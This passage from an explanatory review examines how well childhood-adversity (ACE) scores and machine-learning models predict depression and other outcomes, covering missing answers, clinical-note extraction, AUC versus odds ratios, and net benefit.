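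Fitting no pattern does not mean that David's risk is low, because the procedure is designed to avoid wrongly including profiles and leaves out any without enough evidence. The accuracy figures Zhang and colleagues published for 2022 imply that roughly a fifth of people with a count of exactly 3 had a diagnosis of depression, which is above 17.2%. Ben fits no pattern either, since all 17 require at least three kinds of adversity. Anna fits the second pattern unless she answers that an adult made her feel safe all of the time, so her classification depends on one answer.

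A pattern's absence from the list does not show that the experiences in it are harmless. In the Democratic half, a pattern that included divorce made the list while a similar one with imprisonment did not, although the evidence for both was very strong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this resulted from how the procedure divides its 5% allowance for error.

They also required the patterns to hold in both halves of the data, but this check was uneven. They had committed in advance to yes/no coding for the test in the Democratic half. Under that coding, household mental illness passed the threshold on its own, so the 13 patterns that include it passed automatically.

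The researchers then tested the patterns on 27,652 people from the 2022 BRFSS. At a specificity of 0.95, the patterns had a sensitivity of 0.24, compared with 0.19 for an ACE-score cutoff of seven or more. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as a 26% gain. About 5,500 people in the sample had a diagnosis, so the patterns found around 280 more of them than the cutoff did but still missed about 4,200.

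Even that gain may be too large, because the count used for comparison seems to give points for nearly normal childhoods, which would make it easier to outperform. It adds a point for every item above zero, and "most of the time" is level 1 on the question about feeling safe. A respondent who felt safe most of the time therefore appears to get a point for emotional neglect, and the question about basic needs works the same way. The paper's yes/no coding of emotional neglect is stricter and gives a point only for "never" or "a little of the time". It is hard to be sure which rule the researchers applied, though. The looser rule should leave fewer people with a count of zero, but the share with zero was 33% in the 2022 test and 32% in the 2023 data, where the stricter rule was supposedly used.

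The published list of yes/no codings also appears to contain a misprint that reverses the item on basic needs. It gives a point to people whose needs an adult met some, most or all of the time. Under that coding, nearly everyone would have at least one ACE, but 15,842 of the 49,547 respondents had none. Anyone who copied the coding would build a feature that counts having basic needs met as an adverse experience.

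A further limitation is that the outcome was any past diagnosis of depression, reported in the same survey as the childhood histories, so the patterns did not predict anything that happened later. A clinic can learn about a past diagnosis without a model, by asking the patient. Some respondents may also have become depressed at 15, before part of the adversity took place. Others were depressed but never saw a doctor, and they were counted as healthy.

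### Blank answers

Zhang and colleagues excluded everyone who had skipped a question about ACEs or depression, but a clinic cannot exclude a patient for the same reason. Suppose Anna skips the question on household mental illness and Ben skips the one on sexual abuse. Their scores then depend on how the model's builder treats blank answers.

| Treatment of the blank | Anna (full score 4) | Ben (full score 1) |
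|---|---|---|
| Leave the person out | No score | No score |
| Count it as "no" | 3 | 0 |
| Average the answered items | 3/9, equivalent to 3.3 out of 10 | 0/9, equivalent to 0 |
| Fill in a probability | 3.6 | 0.1 |

In the last row, we suppose that 60% of people with Anna's other answers report household mental illness and 10% of people with Ben's other answers report sexual abuse.

The 1998 study excluded some people, including the 753 whose answers about sexual abuse were incomplete. As a check, Felitti and colleagues added the people with missing answers back in and counted every blank as no exposure. The associations were nearly identical, and they concluded that the exclusions had not affected their results. But the associations might well have been just as similar if many of the blanks had hidden abuse. Even if half of the 753 had been sexually abused, they would make up only about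 5% of the people counted as free of sexual abuse, too few to change the averages much. For Ben, the same treatment is a serious problem, because a model that treats his blank as "no" gives him the lowest risk it can.

Ruberu and colleagues instead divided the number of adverse events a person reported by the number of questions that person answered. The result always lies between 0 and 1, which helped them apply a model built on six ACE questions to two cohorts that had only five of them. Averaging assumes that people would have said "yes" to the questions they left blank as often as to the ones they answered. That is doubtful for sexual abuse, which 7.9% of respondents left blank in 1998, when no other category was left blank by more than 1.9%. Averaging also doesn't help with Ben, who gets a 0 because his other answers are all "no". The same childhood can also get a different value in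 each dataset, since one event counts for 0.17 with six questions and 0.20 with five.

Replacing a missing answer with an estimated probability uses more of the available information. It assumes that people who skip a question would have answered it like people who gave similar answers to other questions, which fails if people who were abused are more likely to skip it. A model builder can also treat "no answer" as a separate feature. If people who decline to answer the question on sexual abuse have more depression, the model will learn this from the data. It may then predict poorly in a clinic where patients leave the question blank for another reason, such as not noticing that the form continues on the back.

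### Codes and linked records

Developers can use health records to identify adversity without asking anyone about it. Doctors record diagnoses using standard codes, such as those in the International Classification of Diseases, which include codes for maltreatment. A developer can set a feature to 1 if such a code appears in a patient's record and to 0 otherwise. A code appears only if someone noticed what happened, judged it to be maltreatment and chose the code, so a 0 may mean that nothing happened, that nobody asked, or that the doctor wrote it in the notes but never coded it.

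*How Often, where and by whom are Adverse Experiences Recorded in Clinical Records* cites two British studies that found gaps in records of adverse experiences. In the files of 400 users of community mental health teams, 87% of the core assessments contained nothing about adverse experiences. In a service for people with early psychosis, 26% of 296 patients had no evidence of childhood trauma on file, and for another 19% the notes contained too little information to tell. A yes/no feature in a model would give both groups a 0, although the answer is unknown for about two in five of the patients in these groups combined. A third value for "unknown" would keep the groups separate. The study of community teams also found less documentation for people with a psychotic diagnosis, so a 0 is less reliable for them than for other patients.

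The date of an entry matters too. A psychiatrist treating an adult for depression is more likely than a surgeon to ask about childhood. If a feature draws on notes written after the diagnosis, depressed patients will have more recorded adversity partly because someone asked them. A model built on such data would look accurate but fail on patients not yet diagnosed.

Much of what doctors know about a child's home is in the parents' records. Researchers in England therefore linked the records of 211,393 children with those of their mothers and developed 63 indicators of adversity, covering problems such as the mother's mental illness, her substance misuse and violence from her partner. In the two years before and after the birth, 39% of the pairs had at least one indicator. In 72% of these pairs, the indicators appeared only in the mother's record, so a model that used only the child's record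 would have scored most of these children as having no adversity.

The indicators distinguished mother-child pairs with recorded maltreatment or partner violence from other pairs with an AUC of 0.85. That figure measures agreement with doctors' records, so any violence the doctors missed counts as absent. Linking children's records only to their mothers' also leaves out information in their fathers' records. If Anna's father had told only his own doctor about his drinking, linking her records to her mother's would not reveal it.

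### Reading clinical notes

Codes leave out most of the detail that clinicians write down. *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives* describes this problem in Australian child-protection data, whose fixed fields record little about the type of maltreatment or the help a child needs. That detail is often in free text, which software has to search to find it.

One approach starts from an ontology, a structured vocabulary that defines concepts and the links between them. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Recommendation System by Leveraging the Semantics of Adverse Childhood Experiences*, Ammar and Shaban-Nejad (2020) built a prototype chat assistant on an ontology of ACEs. The ontology has hundreds of concepts and includes statements such as "stress is a risk factor for asthma". When a parent mentions lead paint at home, the assistant can infer that someone in the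 household may need an early check for asthma. For ACEs, it counts the positive answers, as the usual ACE score does, and uses the total to suggest what to screen for.

An ontology written for reasoning can work badly as a list of search terms. In *Adverse Childhood Experiences Identification from Clinical Notes with Ontologies and NLP*, Wu, Smith and Wu (2022) took 38 concepts from the same ontology, added 20 narrower ones, and searched 59,652 hospital discharge summaries. The 20 narrower concepts produced 195 mentions. All 58 produced 145,105, of which 102,563 were the word "Medicine". The count of 195 may be low because intensive-care summaries are a poor place to look for childhood history. But a feature based on all 58 concepts would mostly record that the patient had been in hospital.

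A keyword search can pick up a relative's experience instead of the patient's. Suppose the file of Anna's daughter contains the sentence "Mother grew up with an alcoholic father; patient denies any abuse." The search finds both "alcoholic father" and "abuse", though neither is true of the girl. Several ACEs are facts about relatives, however, so software can't ignore every sentence about a relative. If the next sentence reports that the mother is depressed, that counts for the daughter. Software has to work out who had the experience, how that person is related to the patient, and whether it happened during the patient's childhood.

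*Locating Youth Exposed to Parental Justice Involvement in the Electronic Health Record* gives an idea of how often a search for a parent's history picks up someone else's. The researchers wanted to find children whose parents had been in contact with the justice system. A keyword search had a precision (positive predictive value) of 61%, and a language model raised it to 92%. Of the 387 notes the model flagged wrongly, 54% did describe contact with the justice system, but by the patient or someone else, such as a sibling, rather than a parent.

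Definitions also cause errors. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) compared large language models with expert annotators and found that the models overused the label "child abuse". In one case involving a child of 7 and another of 11 or 12, the experts chose "sexual harassment" because both were minors, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic added "child abuse". The standard ACE questionnaire uses an age gap of at least five years, so the same event would count if the older child was 12 but not 11. A model therefore needs the exact definition behind a feature, and the note may omit the fact that decides the case.

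Training and testing such systems requires notes labelled by experts, and labelling is slow. Holderness, Atwood and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation of Trauma-related Linguistic Features in Psychiatric Electronic Health Records*, had clinical experts mark traumatic events in only 101 records. The tutorial *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health Notes* warns that clinical validation of these models lags behind their use, which is now common among clinicians.

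The most recent results, which concern related problems rather than ACEs, are good. Kormilitzin and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on notes about self-harm. It reached an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines precision P and sensitivity S into one figure:

F1 = 2PS / (P + S)

*Characterizing Documented Psychosocial Stressors in Pediatric Psychiatric Emergencies* used an open model from OpenAI to look for sleep, school and peer problems in 22,270 intake notes from a children's hospital. Four people also read 50 of the notes. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 depending on the problem, and from 0.70 to 0.93 with the model included as another reader. The model marked each problem as detected, negated or indeterminate, which distinguishes problems ruled out in a note from those the note leaves unclear or doesn't mention.

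The researchers also ran each of the 50 notes through the model 50 times. When it always gave the same answer, it agreed with the human readers 83% of the time on average. When it gave its most common answer in fewer than 80% of the runs, agreement was 43%. A hospital could have a person review the notes that get inconsistent answers.

Small errors add up when a model extracts a whole ACE history. If the model gets each of ten features right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right for only about 60% of patients. These mistakes would be in addition to any gaps left by what the patient didn't disclose or the clinician didn't record.

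A model that is accurate at one hospital may not be accurate at another. *On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers* describes a model trained to detect homelessness from one hospital's notes. Its F1 score was 0.92 on further notes from the same source and 0.07 at another institution. Newer models follow written instructions and do not need training on local notes, so their accuracy should vary less between hospitals. But hospitals differ in their abbreviations, their templates and what their staff record, so each hospital would still need to check the extracted features against a sample of its own records.

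## Why a strong risk factor can be a poor predictor for one person

Even if every answer about Anna's childhood were accurate and a model received them all correctly, her ACE score could still be a poor guide to whether she will become ill. In a 2021 study of screening, Baldwin and colleagues measured how poorly ACE scores predict individual illness, using two groups that researchers had followed since childhood.

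### A test in two cohorts

The two groups were British twins in the E-Risk study and New Zealanders in the Dunedin study. The twins' ACE scores came from home visits during childhood. The New Zealanders each had two scores, one from their childhood files and one from what they recalled at 38. The researchers assessed health at 18 in E-Risk and at 45 in Dunedin, so in all three comparisons the information on adversity was recorded years before the outcome was measured.

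The study covered seven mental health problems (depression, anxiety, self-harm, suicide attempts, ADHD, and dependence on alcohol or drugs) and six physical ones (obesity, inflammation, asthma, sexually transmitted diseases, poor sleep and daily smoking). The physical list is so broad that 55% of the E-Risk twins with no ACEs had at least one of the six problems at age 18.

The table gives the relative risk for each additional ACE, before and after adjustment for the patient's sex, social disadvantage and earlier health, all of which a doctor would usually know already.

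| ACE score and outcome | Relative risk per ACE | After adjustment | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Risk records, any mental problem | 1.14 (1.10–1.18) | 1.10 (1.06–1.15) | 0.58 |
| E-Risk records, any physical problem | 1.09 (1.07–1.12) | 1.06 (1.04–1.09) | 0.60 |
| Dunedin records, any mental problem | 1.17 (1.08–1.27) | 1.15 (1.06–1.25) | 0.58 |
| Dunedin records, any physical problem | 1.04 (1.01–1.07) | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 0.57 |
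| Dunedin recall, any mental problem | 1.23 (1.14–1.31) | 1.19 (1.10–1.28) | 0.63 |
| Dunedin recall, any physical problem | 1.05 (1.02–1.07) | 1.02 (1.00–1.05) | 0.59 |

Adjusting for the other three facts lowers the relative risks for mental health only a little, so the ACE score contains some information that those facts do not. Yet the AUCs range from 0.57 to 0.63, and random guessing would give 0.5.

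Accuracy varied between single outcomes. These are the best and worst in each group:

| ACE score | Mental, best | Mental, worst | Physical, best | Physical, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Risk records | Drug dependence, 0.66 | Anxiety, 0.56 | Smoking, 0.65 | Asthma, 0.54 |
| Dunedin records | ADHD, 0.62 | Self-harm, 0.54 | Smoking, 0.65 | Poor sleep, 0.52 |
| Dunedin recall | Suicide attempt, 0.74 | Alcohol dependence, 0.56 | Smoking, 0.65 | Sexually transmitted diseases, 0.51 |

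A cutoff of four or more ACEs predicted about as well as the full score. Using only one twin from each E-Risk pair made no real difference to the results.

### Why the odds ratio and the AUC disagree

Of the 259 E-Risk children with four or more ACEs, 146 (56%) had a mental health problem at 18, compared with 216 of the 659 children with none (33%). The crude odds ratio is

(146 / 113) / (216 / 443) = 2.65

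The distribution of children across all ACE scores, including those in the middle, explains how an odds ratio of 2.65 can occur alongside an AUC of 0.58. *Are ACE scores useful for identifying individuals at risk of health problems?* (Baldwin and Danese, 2021) gives the number of children at each score. The split between ill and well children in the three middle rows below is an estimate that assumes each ACE multiplies the risk by 1.14.

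| ACE score | Children | Mental health problem at 18 | No problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 659 | 216 | 443 |
| 1 | 524 | 196 | 328 |
| 2 | 352 | 150 | 202 |
| 3 | 215 | 104 | 111 |
| 4 or more | 259 | 146 | 113 |
| Total | 2,009 | 812 | 1,197 |

Scores are distributed similarly in the two right-hand columns. About half of the children with a problem scored 0 or 1, as did nearly two-thirds of the children without one. If one child is picked at random from each column, the child with the problem has the higher score 48% of the time, the other child does 30% of the time, and they tie 22% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.59, close to the published 0.58.

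The AUC would still have been 0.60 if the study had included only the children in the top and bottom rows, so the odds ratio's omission of the 1,091 children in the middle is only a small part of the explanation. With a risk of 56% in one group and 33% in the other, many children with no ACEs are ill and many with four are well.

The problem isn't peculiar to ACEs. Suppose that some score forms a bell curve among people who become ill and another bell curve, equally wide, among people who don't. If the averages of the curves are d standard deviations apart, then

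AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Each standard deviation on the score multiplies the odds of illness by e^d. The next table works this out for several AUCs. The overlap is the share of their area that the two curves have in common, and the odds ratio compares someone one standard deviation above a given point with someone one standard deviation below it.

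| AUC | d | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.29 | 89% | 1.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 71% | 4.4 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 55% | 11 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 36% | 37 |

This is only a rough guide to scale, because ACE scores cluster at zero instead of forming a bell curve. Epidemiologists regard an odds ratio of 4 as large because it usually takes substantial confounding to produce one. But it is too small to reliably separate the ill from the well, and hardly any single exposure has an odds ratio large enough to do so.

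The group finding can still be correct. A model that gave every E-Risk child with four or more ACEs a 56% risk and every child with none a 33% risk would be well calibrated in that cohort, but it would barely help identify which children later became ill.

### One thousand adults

Depression in the BRFSS is a more favourable case. When Zhang and colleagues tested their high-risk patterns on the 2022 survey, they also published results for each cutoff on the ordinary count. About 20% of the respondents had been diagnosed with depression at some time. For a cutoff of four or more, sensitivity was 0.45 and specificity 0.83. Among 1,000 adults like these, the results would be:

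| | Diagnosed with depression | Not diagnosed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 4 or more | 90 | 136 | 226 |
| Score below 4 | 110 | 664 | 774 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Although the odds ratio in this table is 4.0, the rule misses more people with depression than it identifies, and 136 of the 226 people it flags do not have depression. Andrea Danese was referring to both kinds of error when he called allocating help by ACE scores alone "a risky strategy" in King's College London's *Screening for adverse childhood experiences (ACEs) has low accuracy*.

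The published sensitivities at successive cutoffs imply how many of the missed cases had each score. Of the 110, about 32 scored 0, another 32 scored 1, 26 scored 2 and 20 scored 3. People who scored 0 had the lowest risk, around 10%, but there were about 336 of them, so they still accounted for many cases. Raising the cutoff to seven or more makes about half of the flags correct, but the rule then misses even more cases, 81% of the people with depression.

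The same figures show how much a single flag conceals. The average risk in the flagged group is 40%, but it is about 33% for people who score exactly 4, like Anna, and 57% for people who score 9 or more. For people who score 1, like Ben, it is about 15%. (All of these are rough, since the published figures have only two decimals.)

Together, the nine cutoffs imply an AUC of about 0.69, well above the E-Risk and Dunedin results for mental health. Part of the difference is probably because the BRFSS outcome was a past diagnosis. The AUC is likely to be lower for predicting depression that hasn't started yet.

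### When the outcome is rare

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, depends on the base rate as well as on the rule:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

For the 1,000 adults this is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.136), or 40%. Suppose the clinic used the same cutoff for an outcome that affects 1% of people, and that sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Then

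PPV = 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.1683) = 2.6%

Of 10,000 adults, 100 would have the outcome. The clinic would flag 45 of them, along with 1,683 people who did not have it.

The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.45 / 0.17, or about 2.6. Being flagged multiplies a person's odds of the outcome by that number, whatever the base rate. Odds of 1 to 4 become 2.6 to 4, which is a serious risk, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 2.6 to 99, a risk of less than 3%.

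In practice, sensitivity and specificity would vary by outcome, because adversity is more closely tied to some outcomes than to others. Suicidality is one of the most closely tied. In *Predicting Mental Health Risk from Early-Life Adversity*, Johnson, Parker and Wade (2026) analysed data on 7,608 adults in a recent Canadian survey, whose interviewers had asked about six experiences before the age of 16. All six were direct violence, sexual abuse or seeing adults at home hit each other, so the count leaves out divorce and other weaker predictors. The odds of suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts in the past year were nearly eight times as high among people with four or more experiences as among people with none.

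But only 3.6% of the sample had been suicidal in that year. Among 1,000 such adults, a cutoff of four would flag 70, 8 of whom had been suicidal, and miss another 28 who had been. Lowering the cutoff to one would catch 77% of the suicidal people but flag half the population, and only about 5% of those flags would be correct. The AUC was 0.67 for suicidality and between 0.62 and 0.64 for anxiety, mood and substance use disorders. Johnson and colleagues had thought that focusing on severe adversity might improve prediction, and that surveying people during the pandemic, when mental illness was more common, might too. Neither seems to have helped much, though a six-item list and a ten-item list are hard to compare directly.

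Meehan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed the original San Diego data in 2022. They evaluated both the cutoff of four and the full score, and found low sensitivity and low positive predictive values across the health problems they examined. The likelihood ratios corresponded to minimal to moderate increases in risk. In the 1998 paper, 5.6% of people with four or more exposures had heart disease, which is the cutoff's positive predictive value for that outcome.

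Both re-examinations also report high specificity and a high negative predictive value, meaning that most unflagged people did not have the outcome. These results are weak support for Johnson and colleagues' suggestion that a low score may help to rule out poor mental health. In their data, 97% of people below the cutoff had not been suicidal in the past year, compared with 96% of the whole sample. Flagging nobody would have given a negative predictive value of 96% and a specificity of 100%.

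### Whether a weak score is worth using

A rule can make many mistakes and still be better than the alternatives. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which neither the AUC nor the odds ratio takes into account. Net benefit does, by converting false alarms into the same unit as correct flags:

Net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here TP is the number of correct flags, FP is the number of false alarms, N is the number of people, and t is the probability of illness at which acting becomes worthwhile (the action threshold). At a threshold of 10%, a clinic accepts nine false alarms for each correct flag, so a false alarm is weighted one-ninth (0.10 / 0.90) as heavily as a correct flag.

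The comparison has to include the two policies that require no questionnaire, which are to act on everybody and to act on nobody. For the 1,000 adults:

| Policy | Threshold 10% | Threshold 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Act on everyone | 0.200 − 0.800 × 1/9 = 0.111 | 0.200 − 0.800 × 3/7 = −0.143 |
| Act on scores of 4 or more | 0.090 − 0.136 × 1/9 = 0.075 | 0.090 − 0.136 × 3/7 = 0.032 |
| Act on no one | 0 | 0 |

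A threshold of 10% might suit something quick and harmless, such as a few questions about mood. The clinic should then ask everyone, because using the ACE score to decide whom to ask would lower the net benefit from 0.111 to 0.075. A threshold of 30% might suit a long specialist assessment, where needless referrals take up scarce appointments. Referring everyone would then do more harm than good, while using the score would have a net benefit of 0.032, equivalent to finding 32 people with depression per 1,000 without any false alarms.

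In the earlier table, people below the score's cutoff have a 14% risk and people above it have a 40% risk. A clinic that would act at a risk below 14% should therefore act on everyone, and one that requires a risk above 40% should act on nobody. Using the score is the best of the three policies when the clinic's threshold is between those two figures. For the imaginary outcome with a 1% base rate, the same reasoning gives a range of 0.7% to 2.6%. That range is narrow, but a threshold within it could be reasonable if the outcome is very serious and the response imposes very little burden.

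This calculation overstates the score's usefulness in some ways. It counts finding a past diagnosis as a benefit, though a clinic could simply ask about it. It leaves out the time the questions take and the distress they may cause, and it assumes that every correct flag leads to help that works. It also compares the score only with flagging everyone or no one, when the clinic could instead use a short questionnaire about current symptoms. Still, the calculation shows that an AUC below 0.7 is not by itself a reason to reject a score, and that no single cutoff is right for every purpose.

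### The warning from the original study's co-author

Robert Anda, who helped design the ACE score, and his colleagues oppose using any score or range of scores as a cutoff for decisions about individuals. Their 2020 commentary contrasts the score with blood pressure and blood lipids, which doctors measure against reference standards, with thresholds for acting on the results. The ACE score has no such standard. Westchester Libraries' *Are ACEs appropriate as a screening tool* reproduces the commentary's conclusions.

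Anda and colleagues' main example is California's ACEs Aware programme, which pays health providers to screen patients for ACEs. Its algorithm combined the ACE score with a list of 35 health conditions to place each patient at low, medium or high risk of "toxic stress", a lasting disturbance of the body's stress response. Anda and colleagues objected that most cases of heart disease, cancer or diabetes have causes other than ACEs. A patient's diabetes could therefore count towards a high-risk label even if it had nothing to do with ACEs. They expected the algorithm to overestimate some people's risk and underestimate others', and they wanted the US Preventive Services Task Force, which reviews the evidence for screening programmes, to assess it first.

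The American College of Preventive Medicine later agreed. In its position statement, Sherin and colleagues support measuring ACEs in whole populations but not screening individual patients for them.

Taken literally, Anda's statement that the score is not predictive for individuals is too strong. Knowing that someone in the BRFSS scored 4 or more raises the probability of a depression diagnosis from 20% to 40%. Every medical probability for one person comes from data on groups, including those based on blood pressure. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar dispute about tools that predict whether an offender will be violent again. Critics say the margins of error around any one person's risk are too wide to base a decision on. Defenders reply that a flawed estimate may still be more accurate than a professional's unaided judgement.

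The defenders' point is valid, but it supports the ACE score less than it might support a better tool. An estimate is useful only if it changes a decision, and a shift from 20% to 40% will change only some decisions. The estimate should also describe people reasonably like the patient, and people with the same ACE score can have had very different childhoods. Meehan, Lewis and Danese (2026) point out in *Is ACE screening doing more harm than good?* that two children who each score 4 can therefore need different kinds of help.

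### What defenders of the score can say

Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the E-Risk and Dunedin records took years to build up, whereas a patient fills in a clinic's screening form in a few minutes. But the form would probably predict poorly too, because the Dunedin participants' own answers at 38, which are much closer to what a clinic would collect, yielded AUCs of only 0.63 for mental health and 0.59 for physical health. The slightly higher figure for mental health is consistent with the finding that recalled adversity is more closely associated with mental illness than recorded adversity is.

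The cohort studies tested a count of types of adversity, so a measure that included the severity, timing and duration of each experience might predict better. The frequency-based patterns that Zhang and colleagues found suggest that adding frequency, at least, may improve prediction only modestly. Using a single important adversity does not seem to solve the problem either. Meehan, Lewis and Danese cite a 2023 British study in which mothers' depression and violence between parents also predicted adolescent depression poorly for individuals.

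An average across outcomes can hide better results for the ones that matter. In Dunedin, the AUC for suicide attempts was 0.74, far better than 0.58, and the best result in the San Diego data was 0.76. But the Dunedin figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.88. It is also the highest of 39 results (13 outcomes, each tested with three versions of the score), so luck has probably inflated it. The corresponding AUC from the Dunedin childhood records was at most 0.62, the best result for any mental health problem. Suicide attempts are also uncommon, which keeps the positive predictive value low even when the AUC is fair.

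Vincent Felitti, the first author of the 1998 study, disagrees with Anda, its second. In *The Importance of Screening for Adverse Childhood Experiences*, Gordon and Felitti (2023) respond directly to the American College of Preventive Medicine. They accept that many but not all people with these experiences will suffer lasting damage, and they describe the score as a screen, not a diagnosis. They value it because it brings abuse to a doctor's attention. Asking the questions may uncover ongoing abuse of a child. It may also explain why an adult smokes or drinks heavily, which could change how the doctor tries to help.

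This defence mostly avoids the statistical objection, because it gives the questionnaire a different purpose. If the aim is to find a child who needs protection now, the form should be judged on whether it detects abuse, not on its AUC for depression at 45. Baldwin and Danese also allow for this use if effective help is available. But a form that detects abuse doesn't need a total or a cutoff at four. One "yes" about sexual abuse would be enough to identify Ben, even though his score of 1 puts him in the low-risk group.

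The ACE score doesn't have to be used alone. Thurston and colleagues advise against ACE screening as a way to predict adult diagnoses, but they think clinicians may still find it useful to consider ACEs within a broader assessment of a patient's circumstances. Baldwin and Danese suggest giving more weight to the most predictive adversities, or combining the score with facts about what protects a person or makes them more vulnerable. The adjusted relative risks are somewhat encouraging, because the score kept most of its association with later mental illness after the researchers accounted for sex, disadvantage and earlier health. But a feature can have a clear independent association and still hardly change how a model ranks people, for the same reason that an odds ratio of 2.65 can go with an AUC of 0.58. The 2021 study calculated its AUCs for the ACE score by itself, so it doesn't show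 how much the score would add to a model that already included sex, disadvantage and earlier health.

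## What machine learning models achieve with childhood adversity data

An ACE score alone predicts illness poorly. Machine learning studies combine ACEs with dozens of other features, such as income, sleep, current symptoms and parents' mental health, and the best of them report AUCs above 0.8. A high AUC doesn't show that the ACEs improved the prediction, however. What a model predicts also matters. Some models predict an illness people already have, some predict an illness that starts later, and some predict the adversity itself.

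### Illnesses people already have

Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *Can adverse childhood experiences predict chronic health conditions?*, used the answers of about 53,000 adults to the 2021 BRFSS to predict 13 conditions, including stroke, diabetes and depression. The features were the ACE answers, the total ACE score, health behaviours such as smoking, and social circumstances such as income and insurance. They compared five algorithms, including logistic regression and the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. For each condition, they trained the models on 80% of the sample and tested them on the other 20%. The best AUC was 0.784 for diabetes, 0.705 for depression and 0.627 for asthma.

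Those AUCs are probably too low. In the published results, accuracy and AUC are the same to three decimals for nearly every model. This happens when someone calculates AUC from a model's yes/no answers instead of its probabilities, in a test group where half of the people have the condition. Yes/no answers discard most of the model's ranking of people by risk. If the scores of people with and without depression form equally wide bell curves, the reported 0.705 for depression corresponds to a true AUC of about 0.78.

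Han and Shin (2026) used machine learning to predict depression from 39 predictors in 34,225 adults from the 2023 BRFSS. *The impact of adverse childhood experiences and social determinants of mental health* (2026), from the Australian Institute of Family Studies (AIFS), summarises their work for practitioners. The strongest predictor was having lived as a child with someone who was mentally ill or suicidal. Others were sex, the total ACE score, loneliness, unemployment and barriers to healthcare. AIFS advises practitioners to be aware of these predictors but gives no accuracy figure, so practitioners can't tell from the summary how often the models are wrong.

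These models don't predict anything that happens later, and neither do the high-risk patterns that Zhang and colleagues found in the BRFSS, because people reported their childhood experiences and their illnesses in the same interview. The models also can't separate causes from consequences. For example, loneliness may lead to depression, but depression can also make people withdraw from their friends.

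### Illnesses that start later

Three teams have built models on the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which has followed almost 12,000 American children since they were 9 or 10. Hill, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of mental health risk in adolescents*, trained neural networks to predict which children would move into the group at highest psychiatric risk within a year. A model that used the children's current symptoms reached an AUC of 0.84, and one that used only possible causes, such as ACEs and family history, reached 0.75. Sleep problems were the most influential predictor, ahead of ACEs, and adding brain scans did not improve the predictions. In Duke University's account of the work, the researcher Jonathan Posner suggests that pediatricians could use the model to "immediately know" whether a child is at high risk, but an AUC of 0.84, though good,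 is far too low for that certainty.

Hou, Mortel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the onset of mental health problems in adolescents*, selected ABCD children whose parents reported no clinically significant problems at the start, and predicted who would cross the clinical threshold one or two years later. They trained random forests to predict six kinds of problem from symptoms, brain scans and known risk factors such as family conflict and poor sleep. The AUC ranged from 0.69 for physical complaints to 0.85 for anxiety. Nearly all the predictive power came from symptoms too mild to count as a problem, and the models generally predicted better without the other features. A simple sum of a few symptom answers predicted onset as well as the random forests did.

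This is partly because a child just below the threshold needs only a small change to cross it, and because the same parents filled in the questionnaire both times. Still, the result held in a separate group of ABCD children without usable scans, where the AUCs were 0.78 to 0.90. In that group, 110 children developed attention problems and 3,036 stayed well. Suppose the simple sum has a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 71%, the highest sensitivity that Hou and colleagues report in this group for any of the six problems at about that specificity. It would flag 78 of the 110 children who developed attention problems and 304 who stayed well, so about one in five flagged children would have developed the problems.

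In *Predicting mental health trajectories after potentially traumatic events*, Tutus, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) studied the 4,141 ABCD children who had experienced at least one traumatic event, such as a serious accident, violence at home or a sudden bereavement. They grouped the children by how their symptoms developed over three years, then used 37 features from the start of the study to separate children with lasting problems from those with few or none. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the sample and tests it on the rest, the AUC was 0.715 for anxiety and low mood and 0.828 for aggression and rule-breaking.

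Both figures exclude the children with mild problems, who made up 33% of the sample for anxiety and low mood and 49% for aggression and rule-breaking. Telling the extremes apart is easier than ranking everyone, and a clinic has no way to exclude the middle group before running the model.

The study closest to routine care had the worst results. Clinicians at mental health services in Calgary had asked 6,100 patients under 18, or their parents, about the ten standard ACEs. *Can the adverse childhood experiences (ACEs) checklist be utilized to predict emergency department visits* (Bhattarai, Dimitropoulos and colleagues, 2021) combined the answers with age, sex, diagnosis and type of service to predict whether a patient would go to an emergency department within a year. Its models used LASSO, a form of logistic regression that shrinks the weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. One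 version had an AUC of 0.698 on the patients it was trained on and 0.604 on the quarter held back for testing. Among patients it gave a risk above 75%, only 43% made a visit, compared with 42% of the whole sample.

Most of the first visits were for medical conditions, which may have little to do with a child's home. But the models also failed when Bhattarai and colleagues tried to predict only visits for mental illness.

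*Activity-function transitions and interpretable machine learning for predicting incident depressive symptoms* (Lin, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that its developers, unusually, tested in another country. They built it on 1,920 people from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing (ELSA) and tested it on 2,015 from the American Health and Retirement Study (HRS). Everyone was at least 50, reported at least one ACE and had no depressive symptoms at the start. The model, a random forest, predicted who would have symptoms about eight years later, with an AUC of 0.701 in England and 0.693 in the United States. Its eleven features include walking speed, grip strength, falls and arthritis, but not ACEs, which the researchers used only to choose the participants.

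### Adversity itself

A model could also look for children at risk of adversity, so that they can get help before they are harmed. Tawiah, Appiah and White (2025), in *Predicting Adverse Childhood Experiences from Family Environment Factors*, used data from a US national survey of children's health to classify 63,239 children as having no ACEs, one ACE, or two or more, based on features of their family, school and neighbourhood. A random forest did best of ten algorithms, with an accuracy of 82%.

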